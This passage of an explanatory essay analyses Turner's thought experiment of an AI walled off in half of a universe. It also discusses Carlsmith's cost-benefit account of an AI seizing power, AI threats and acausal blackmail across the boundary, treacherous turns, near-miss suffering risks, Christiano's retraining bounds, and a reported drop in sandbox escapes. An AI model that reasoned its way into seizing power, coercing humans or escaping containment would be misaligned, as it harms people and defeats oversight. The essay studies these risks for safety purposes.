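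Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalizing theories of the world that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that an accurate theory needs more memory if it tracks the AI's effects on the outside world as well as events in the room. Under this assumption, they prove that a severe enough penalty makes it very likely that the AI will eventually settle on theories in which its outside influence can't affect its current reward. They don't prove the assumption, and the result guarantees nothing about early episodes. No one could run the algorithm either, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

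Still, the design supports Turner's emphasis on incentives better than the divided universe does, because the AI keeps its influence and loses only its reason to seek power. Accidents remain possible because the AI is rewarded for convincing the operator, so its answers need to be right only where the operator could spot a mistake. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since people could find the faulty answers and improve the procedure. That seems optimistic if the AI advises on something people can't undo, such as releasing a modified virus.

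### Between the extremes

Most realistic cases lie between an AI that can't reach us and one that can take everything with almost no effort or risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that we have to compare an AI's best plan for seizing power with the best thing it could do otherwise, not just show that it has some incentive to seek power. The comparison depends on how satisfied the AI would be without seizing power, how much it wants what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

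Some of these factors can be added to the resource example. Suppose the AI spends its 10 units whether or not the seizure succeeds. If it loses nothing else by failing, it should try whenever the chance of success is above 10%. But if humans would respond to a failed attempt by taking everything it has, the chance must be above about 53%, because the AI would be giving up a certain 100 units for a chance at 190. Suppose the AI is also fairly content with what it has, so that each unit beyond the first 100 is worth only a tenth as much to it. Success is then worth 109, and the AI should try only if its chance is above about 92%. If it also dislikes lying or killing, the threshold is higher still.

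An AI that is almost certain to succeed can ignore most of this. The risk of failure is too small to matter much, and if the AI has many ways of taking over, it can probably find one that doesn't violate its scruples. Even the contented AI would then seize the human half for a gain of 9. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature on AI risk focuses on AIs in this position, which makes the step from wanting some power to taking over the world look easier than it generally is. Thorstad objects to the same step, but Carlsmith is more worried. If AI improves very rapidly, the first superintelligent system might have such an advantage. Other capable AIs could help restrain it, but we would then depend on those AIs not to turn against us too.

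Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of preventing this: shaping what an AI wants and shaping what it can do. Turner's boundary is the extreme case of the second, and its drawback is that humans get no help from an AI that can't affect them. In everyday life, we rely on both when we make theft difficult and teach children that it is wrong.

Taking over could also leave an AI with fewer options in some respects. It could no longer trade with people who had lost everything, or learn what they would have made if left alone. Whether those options matter depends on the AI's goals. In Gallow's example, an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, so stopping to gather resources would only delay it.

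Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires is somewhat biased towards choices that give it more choices later. But this isn't the same as a bias towards power. Such an agent is also biased towards leaving less to chance, and the two biases can conflict, because a plan that keeps many options open is usually less predictable. When a reader of a draft raised one such decision, Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger.

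## What can still go wrong across the boundary

The boundary keeps the AI out of the human half, but humans still care about the AI's half, and an AI might be able to exploit that. In a note to the post, Turner says that an AI with a different decision theory might commit to making things as bad as possible for humans unless it gets everything it wants from their half. Turner sets this aside as beside the point but worth considering.

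### Threats without contact

Suppose the AI wants statues in the human half. It can't build them there, but humans can, though doing so would leave them 30 points worse off. The AI adopts a policy of making its own half 100 points worse for humans if they don't build the statues. No message can cross the boundary, so humans would have to work out that the AI has this policy, and the AI would have to work out whether they had complied.

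If both sides predict each other perfectly, refusing costs humans 100 and complying costs them 30. If the AI sometimes gets it wrong, let p be the probability that it punishes humans who refuse and q the probability that it punishes humans who comply. Complying is then better on average only if

100(p − q) > 30

so p has to exceed q by more than 30 percentage points. If the AI is only guessing, p equals q and humans have built the statues for nothing.

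Humans who follow causal decision theory would refuse even if the AI predicted them perfectly. Nothing they do can change what happens in the AI half, so they would rather save the 30. An AI that follows causal decision theory wouldn't carry out the punishment either, because punishing uses up resources and can't cause anyone to build a statue. The threat therefore works only if neither side follows causal decision theory.

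Functional decision theory is one such way. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes an agent that follows it as choosing the output of its decision function that would lead to the best outcome, instead of choosing the best physical action. Two calculators that add the same numbers will show the same answer, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the AI predicts humans by working through the same reasoning they use, humans who imagine deciding differently should also imagine the AI predicting differently.

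Agents who reason like this might also help each other. LessWrong's entry on *acausal trade* describes two agents who can't communicate, but who each predict what the other wants and do it. Each has to think it likely enough that a suitable partner exists, predict that partner well, and have something worthwhile to offer. They can't rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. *"Fully" acausal trade* applies that term only to agents whose futures never interact, as in the divided universe. Two people in neighbouring rooms might meet later, which gives them ordinary reasons to keep a bargain.

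The humans in Turner's example know more than most agents in this position, because they know that the AI exists and they chose its utility function. But they would also have to predict the policy of an AI that may be much more intelligent than they are. If they can't, they will never work out that the AI is threatening them, so the threat can't influence them.

### Why refusing can work

Even humans who could work out the threat might be better off ignoring it. A blackmail case from the literature on functional decision theory shows why. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000, and once the program is running she can't stop it. She is very good at predicting people, so she starts it only if she expects the victim to pay.

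Once the program is running, a causal decision theorist pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so causal decision theorists are good targets. A functional decision theorist refuses, so the blackmailer leaves her alone. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 payment. If the error rate is above 0.1%, paying is better.

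In the divided universe, refusing can remain the better policy even if the AI makes far more mistakes. If the AI threatens everyone it expects to comply, humans with a policy of complying lose 30. With a policy of refusing, their expected loss is 100 times the probability that the AI misjudges them and punishes them anyway, so refusing is better as long as that probability is below 30%.

The AI would also lose something by carrying out its threat. Suppose the statues are worth 20 to it and it would lose 50 by ruining its own half. If it always follows through when humans refuse, threatening them benefits it on average only if the probability that they comply is above 5/7, or about 71%. If they never comply, it has no reason to make the threat.

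This assumes that the AI considers how humans would respond before it adopts its policy. If it will punish refusal regardless, and predicts humans accurately, humans following functional decision theory would comply and lose only 30. So each side would like to commit first. Neither can show the other that it did, and we can't tell from functional decision theory alone which would give way.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that defenders of the theory judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. By that standard, a blackmail victim should refuse to pay and let the secret come out. This is hard to accept if you already have the blackmailer's letter and could keep the secret by paying $1,000. Humans in the divided universe would never receive a letter, so they can adopt a policy of refusing without facing that choice. A causal decision theorist there would also refuse,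 since paying can't cause the AI to do anything.

A policy of ignoring threats should still allow useful trades, but *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* argues that threats and trades are hard to tell apart by their payoffs alone. Suppose the AI would make its half worth 100 to humans if they built the statues and 0 if they didn't. If the AI would have made that half worth 0 had it never considered influencing humans, this is an offer of trade, and humans gain 70 by accepting. If it would have made that half worth 100, this is a threat. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so humans would have to infer what the AI would have done, which they can't observe.

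### Are the stakes lower?

Readers of *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* disagreed with its title even assuming no threats. One argued that the stakes depend on the humans' utility function: if they care about the AI half, a failure there matters, and if they don't, the stakes are lower only because they don't care. Turner replied that operating something that can easily kill you is higher-stakes than operating something that can't.

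Suppose each half could be worth up to 100 to humans, and a misaligned AI makes everything it can reach worthless. Without the boundary, humans would get 200 less from a misaligned AI than from an aligned one. The boundary reduces that loss to 100, which is still half of everything they could have had.

The proportion depends on how much humans care about the AI half. The table multiplies its value by different weights:

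| Weight on the AI half | At stake without the boundary | At stake with the boundary | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 9% |

The boundary saves the same 100 in every row, which supports Turner. But as the commenter argues, it removes nearly all of the stakes only if humans care very little about the AI half. Being unable to see that half probably wouldn't make them care so little. *Acausal trade* points out that people get upset about suffering in distant countries and the suffering of people who died long ago, and the commenter admitted to caring about places that nobody is watching.

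The boundary makes a clearer difference to whether humans should create the AI at all. Suppose that without the AI, the humans' half is worth 100 and the other half is empty and worth 0. If there is no boundary, creating an AI with probability p of being aligned gives them 200p on average, so it is worth doing only if p is above 50%. With the boundary, they get 100 + 100p on average, which is more than 100 for any p above zero. In this sense the stakes are low, because humans can't end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

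One reader suggested that if the AI did well, people could then release the same system in their own half, perhaps after a trial on the Moon, Pluto or an asteroid. Another asked why anyone should expect an AI that does no harm in an empty region to do none on Earth, where the context is radically different. The first reader had already noticed that the suggestion invites a new kind of treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it gets the chance to do otherwise. People would also have to find out how the AI behaved, which Turner's boundary prevents until the end of time.

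### Suffering in the AI half

The argument for creating the AI assumes that its half can't be worse than empty. Turner acknowledges in the comments that it could be, since the AI could simulate humans on its computers and torture them, and some decision theories seem to lead to this. The AI might do this to carry out a threat.

Turner thinks most mistakes in specifying the goal would just leave the AI's half worthless. For example, the AI might spend eternity stimulating its own reward signal (wireheading). Its makers would have to be quite good at alignment to get it to create humans and harm them, because its goal would have to be about humans.

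People who worry about "near misses" agree with that last step but find it much less comforting, since researchers are trying to become good at alignment. An AI with almost the right goal might fill its half with minds and get something important wrong, whereas an AI that wants paperclips has no particular interest in minds. In the simplest example, the AI's makers describe human values perfectly, but an error reverses the sign of the utility function. The AI then produces whatever humans would hate most, and a more accurate description of their values makes the result worse.

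A less extreme example is an AI that tries to create as many happy beings as possible but slightly misunderstands what makes a mind happy. It might create vast numbers of beings with severe depression or anxiety. This would result in much less suffering than the reversed goal, because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

On this view, the risk of a near miss is close to zero with no alignment research, peaks in between, and is zero with perfect alignment. More research could therefore raise or lower that risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

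The disagreement matters for the decision to create the AI. Suppose it has a 50% chance of being aligned and making its half worth 100, a 49% chance of leaving its half worthless, and a 1% chance of a near miss worth −10,000. The average is 50 − 100 = −50, so humans should leave the half empty, even though Turner is right that most failures would be harmless. If the near miss were only as bad as −1,000, the average would be 40 and they should create the AI, but nobody knows which numbers are realistic.

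There are good reasons to doubt that near misses are the main danger. Engineers could guard against a reversed sign by having independent teams specify the same goal and checking that the specifications match. An AI that is indifferent to humans might simulate suffering minds if doing so helped with some calculation, whereas an AI with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst agony. So a random goal isn't clearly safer overall than a nearly correct one.

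In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Sotala and Gloor argue that risks of suffering on an astronomical scale are comparable to the risk of extinction in severity and probability. They also think superintelligent AI could help prevent such suffering. But nobody could rescue the AI's victims behind Turner's boundary, and humans wouldn't learn about them until it was too late.

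### No second chance

Because of the same isolation, humans can specify the AI's goal only once, so they can't correct ordinary mistakes. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, uses "low-stakes" for almost the opposite situation, in which people and AIs share a world but any small number of the AIs' decisions matters little. The AIs can't quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training, so if they behave badly, people can collect new data and retrain them before anything irreversible happens.

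Christiano makes this precise by comparing an AI with an aligned one. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can matter, T the total number of decisions, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train the AI on what has happened. The aim is for the total loss to grow no faster than

ρk√T

Suppose ρ is 1 and k is 4. Ignoring a constant factor, the loss over 10,000 decisions is at most 400, or 0.04 per decision. Over a million decisions it is at most 4,000, or 0.004 per decision. The AI can keep making mistakes, but the limit on its average loss per decision shrinks as it makes more decisions.

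The value of a decision is the utility we would expect if the AI made that decision and then acted as an aligned AI would. The total loss is the sum of the value the AI gives up at each step. Mathematicians can prove that this sum grows only as fast as √T for simple learning problems, but generally not for neural networks. Christiano still expects something similar to hold for neural networks, because any difficulty in finding the best network would hold back aligned and unaligned AIs alike.

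If this works, developers don't have to anticipate every unfamiliar situation. An AI may handle a new one badly at first, but retraining fixes the problem while the harm is still small. Their main remaining problem is finding a good objective to train on. In the divided universe, humans also have to make sure that the AI pursues that objective in situations they never foresaw. They can never retrain it, so k is effectively infinite and Christiano's bound provides no guarantee.

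Christiano's version isn't automatically safe for people, however. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AIs are doing, things could still go badly wrong one piece at a time. Turner's boundary would protect the human half from this, but it would also remove the feedback that Christiano relies on.

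Developers who isolate a real AI can still observe and correct it, but their barriers are less reliable than Turner's. For example, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape from sandboxes (restricted computing environments) in controlled tests.
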